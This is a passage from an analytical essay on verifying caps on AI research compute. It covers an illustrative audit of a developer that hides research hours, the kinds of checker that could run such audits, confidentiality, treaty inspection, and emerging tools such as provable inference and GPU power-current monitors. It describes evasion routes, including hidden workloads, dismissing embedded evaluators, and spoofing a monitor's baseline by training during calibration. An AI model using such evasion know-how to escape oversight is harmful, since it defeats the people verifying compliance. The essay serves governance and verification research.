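In the innocent case, this is true. In the guilty case, the developer used the chips to serve customers 40% of the time and for research the rest of the time, and deliberately omitted the building from the log.

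| Step (illustrative case) | Innocent cause | Guilty cause |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the records | The missing entries close the gap | The same |
| Request logs | Customers' requests match their bills | The same, because the customers are real |
| Re-run a sample | The requests need 95% of the declared hours | They need 40% |
| Interview staff | Unnecessary | Managers say the servers were waiting for customers; two engineers mention research jobs |
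| Inspect | Unnecessary | The servers used 8.5 GWh, though 4.5 GWh would fit the managers' account |
| Decide | The auditor closes the case | The regulator declares non-compliance |

The two cases first differ at the third step. Corrected records and genuine bills would have satisfied the auditor in both cases, because public figures for how many tokens a chip can produce are too rough to show the difference.

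The re-run alone doesn't prove guilt, because an honest company may keep servers idle in case demand surges. The building's electricity meter shows whether they were idle. If busy chips run at 80% load and idle ones at 18%, as assumed earlier, the hidden research adds 3.9 GWh. That is only 1.4% of the whole fleet's consumption, too little for the fleet-wide check to detect, but it raises this building's consumption 87% above the expected level.

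The hidden *research compute* comes to 8.1 million hours, equivalent to 24,000 H100s running continuously. Under a 15% cap, it would bring the true research share to 17.4%. The logs and the meter don't show how much of it was *internal research inference*, so the auditor would need records of the research jobs to find out.

### When the evidence stays unclear

A guilty developer might refuse to let inspectors in. Nuclear inspectors can presume that an uncooperative country is hiding a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could also make refusal itself a violation.

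In an emergency, the investigators could demand that the developer switch off the chips during the investigation. At the invented rental prices used earlier, $2 an hour for an H100 and $3 for a B200, this would waste about $1.3 million a day for the one building and $35 million a day for the whole fleet. A company could reasonably demand strong evidence before agreeing to switch off the whole fleet.

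Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, to stop a developer from accumulating a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. A regulator could, for instance, count unresolved hours as research. If the 4% gap remained unexplained, a developer that had used its full 15% allowance would be recorded as using 19%, so it would have a good reason to find its missing records.

Cankaya worries about what happens if nobody can tell a fault from fraud. The checks deter very little if a cheat can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if inspectors treat every malfunction as fraud. He wants both sides to test the equipment for typical false alarms and to agree beforehand on steps that always end in a finding of either error or intent. He leaves open how to design those steps.

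He also uses a simple rule for deterrence, that the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the expected gain. By the earlier calculation, a developer that hides 2% of its hours sets off the alarm in 26% of declarations. If investigators can prove half of those cases, the chance of detection is 13%, and the penalty has to be almost eight times the gain.

### Four possible checkers

| Checker | What it may see | Whom it must trust | Penalty behind it |
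|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor paid by the company | Logs, bills and sampled jobs covered by its contract | The company, to supply complete records | A critical report, and legal liability if the declaration is part of a financial disclosure |
| Evaluator with staff inside the company | Roughly what employees can see | The company, to maintain access | Publication, subject to redactions |
| National regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Its own staff and any auditors it licenses | Fines, or a ban on training or using a model |
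| Inspectors from a rival state | Only the results that both sides agreed to release | Their own equipment and colleagues | Sanctions, or an end to the agreement |

An auditor paid by the developer knows how to reconcile accounts but depends on the developer for fees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. An audit firm with one very large AI client could fail that standard. Lifland would like the government to support the auditors, which could include paying them from a levy on developers.

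The best current example of the second kind is METR's work at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require certain redactions. An evaluator inside the company can ask an engineer what a computing job was for, which an accountant often needs to know and can't find in a log. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before outsiders can test it.

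Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, which a bank can't do to its regulator. He also considers METR too small and too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges says accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify many of these people.

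The objection about authority is the most serious for a compute cap, because a company that broke the cap could send the evaluators home. Staffing is also a practical problem, since a declaration would be due every two weeks and METR's team at Anthropic has only six people.

A national regulator could make access compulsory. Amodei now proposes legislation that would require embedded evaluators at all frontier companies. Lifland supports this, along with Amodei's proposals to require tests by government agencies or licensed third parties and to let the government block dangerous models. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Baker and colleagues also worry about abuse and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

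For a domestic cap, a regulator with licensed auditors seems the best of the four options. It could still use embedded evaluators to help judge what jobs were for, as long as the company couldn't dismiss those evaluators.

### What a detailed account gives away

Anthropic says it can't publish commercially sensitive information, including information about compute and training. If the example developer listed its large projects separately and one of them grew from 2% to 12% of the fleet, competitors would guess that a major training run had started. If the chips averaged half their peak 16-bit speed, the additional 10% of the fleet would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in two weeks, so competitors could also estimate the new model's size.

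The company could publish a range instead, such as 60% to 70% for all research compute. That would give the public a rough picture, but ten percentage points of this fleet are 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is far too wide a margin for checking a 15% cap. It could also publish exact figures six months late, when competitors would learn less from them. But a company that slows down only because its competitors do needs to know what they are doing now.

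Lifland does not consider it essential to publish the account. An auditor could see it in full and announce only whether the company had kept to its limit. The public would then have to trust the auditor, so the auditor should at least be free to say what the company made it leave out. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether a finding depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were still hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

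For checks between states, Baker and colleagues would ideally limit each test's output to a yes or a no. A few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm, though leaking a large model's weights or a full dataset may take terabytes. After an alarm, both sides could agree to longer answers and then let more people read the records, starting with the developer's own employees. Even an innocent developer would therefore lose some secrecy in an investigation, which is another reason to keep good records.

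In Cankaya's design, the secure computer that examines the sampled records has no network connection, and confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Several devices from different supply chains repeat the calculations, so neither side has to rely on a chip that the other could have tampered with.

MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a live test of a related method, an evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that was meant to keep both the model and the evaluators' prompts confidential. Normally, evaluators either send their prompts to the model's owner or ask for the weights, which owners almost never hand over. An auditor might use the tested method to run a private classifier on a developer's transcripts, but the test used a small, cheap model and did not involve compute accounts.

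Storing the transcripts is risky when they contain medical or government secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days if nothing looks wrong, or letting large customers store their own and produce them on request. Small customers could vouch for their use instead, since hiding a large violation would require too many of them to lie. But a developer could still serve these customers with a smaller model than it declared and use the computing time saved for something else.

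### From company disclosure to a treaty

In a treaty between the United States and China, each government would be responsible for every large AI cluster on its territory, including any military ones the treaty covered. Inspectors could no longer count on courts or honest cloud providers to expose a false declaration, because the government itself might be behind it. Cankaya proposes that each side distrust any chip it had not made itself, even after inspecting it. Because the inspected side would worry about spies, he suggests that it could insist on inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

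No regulator would have authority over the two governments, so they would have to settle most alarms by talking. Baker and colleagues quote Krass, who recommended in 1985 that parties to arms-control agreements set up a permanent commission of experts to deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to establish an incident hotline with China. The governments could use a hotline to make the first request for clarification, but somebody would still need the right to visit the building.

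A treaty might also start with a simpler rule than a cap on research, such as a limit on how many chips each country may own. Lui notes that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes first verifying that chips run only inference from permitted models, then allowing verified training later. That first step would support a pause in training but not a limit on research agents.

Domestic declarations would give both countries practice. Larsen and Dean argue that regulation will be faster to write and work better if companies have already built and stress-tested the process. Practice at home would help with definitions and logging software more than with trust, since the Chinese government would give little weight to an American auditor's signature. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether the parties can check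 compliance.

### How ready the tools are

In 2025, the United Nations listed the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify then or in the near future. That is plausible for a company that gives inspectors access to its records. Baker and colleagues were more cautious about a state that wants to cheat. They considered interviews and whistleblower programs usable with little preparation, though accomplices might lie or stay loyal. They expected states to get around the technical methods until engineers had made much more progress.

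The field has grown since then. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a model's weights or a company's infrastructure. Two results from November show progress on particular tools.

The first is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), written with researchers from several universities, presents a system called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. An auditor could use them to confirm which model an agent ran on, which is necessary for enforcing a waiting period for new models. The proofs would not show whether the agent was doing research or whether other chips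 were running unrecorded jobs.

The second is a sensor that could detect undeclared training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a coil around a GPU's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (inference and idling), so that anything unusual would raise an alarm. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

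One alarm is too few to establish a rate. But if each of the 17,600 chips in the example developer's building had such a sensor and produced false alarms that often, they would raise 2,000 an hour, so software would have to handle the first steps of the investigation. Kimpson also found that an operator could defeat the monitor by secretly training a model while the inspectors recorded what permitted work looks like. The monitor then missed hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Because it treats inference as normal, it probably would not detect research agents either.

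David (in Somerville) judged on 1 December that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. David also points out that countries would need these tools in order to switch their data centers back on after a shutdown.
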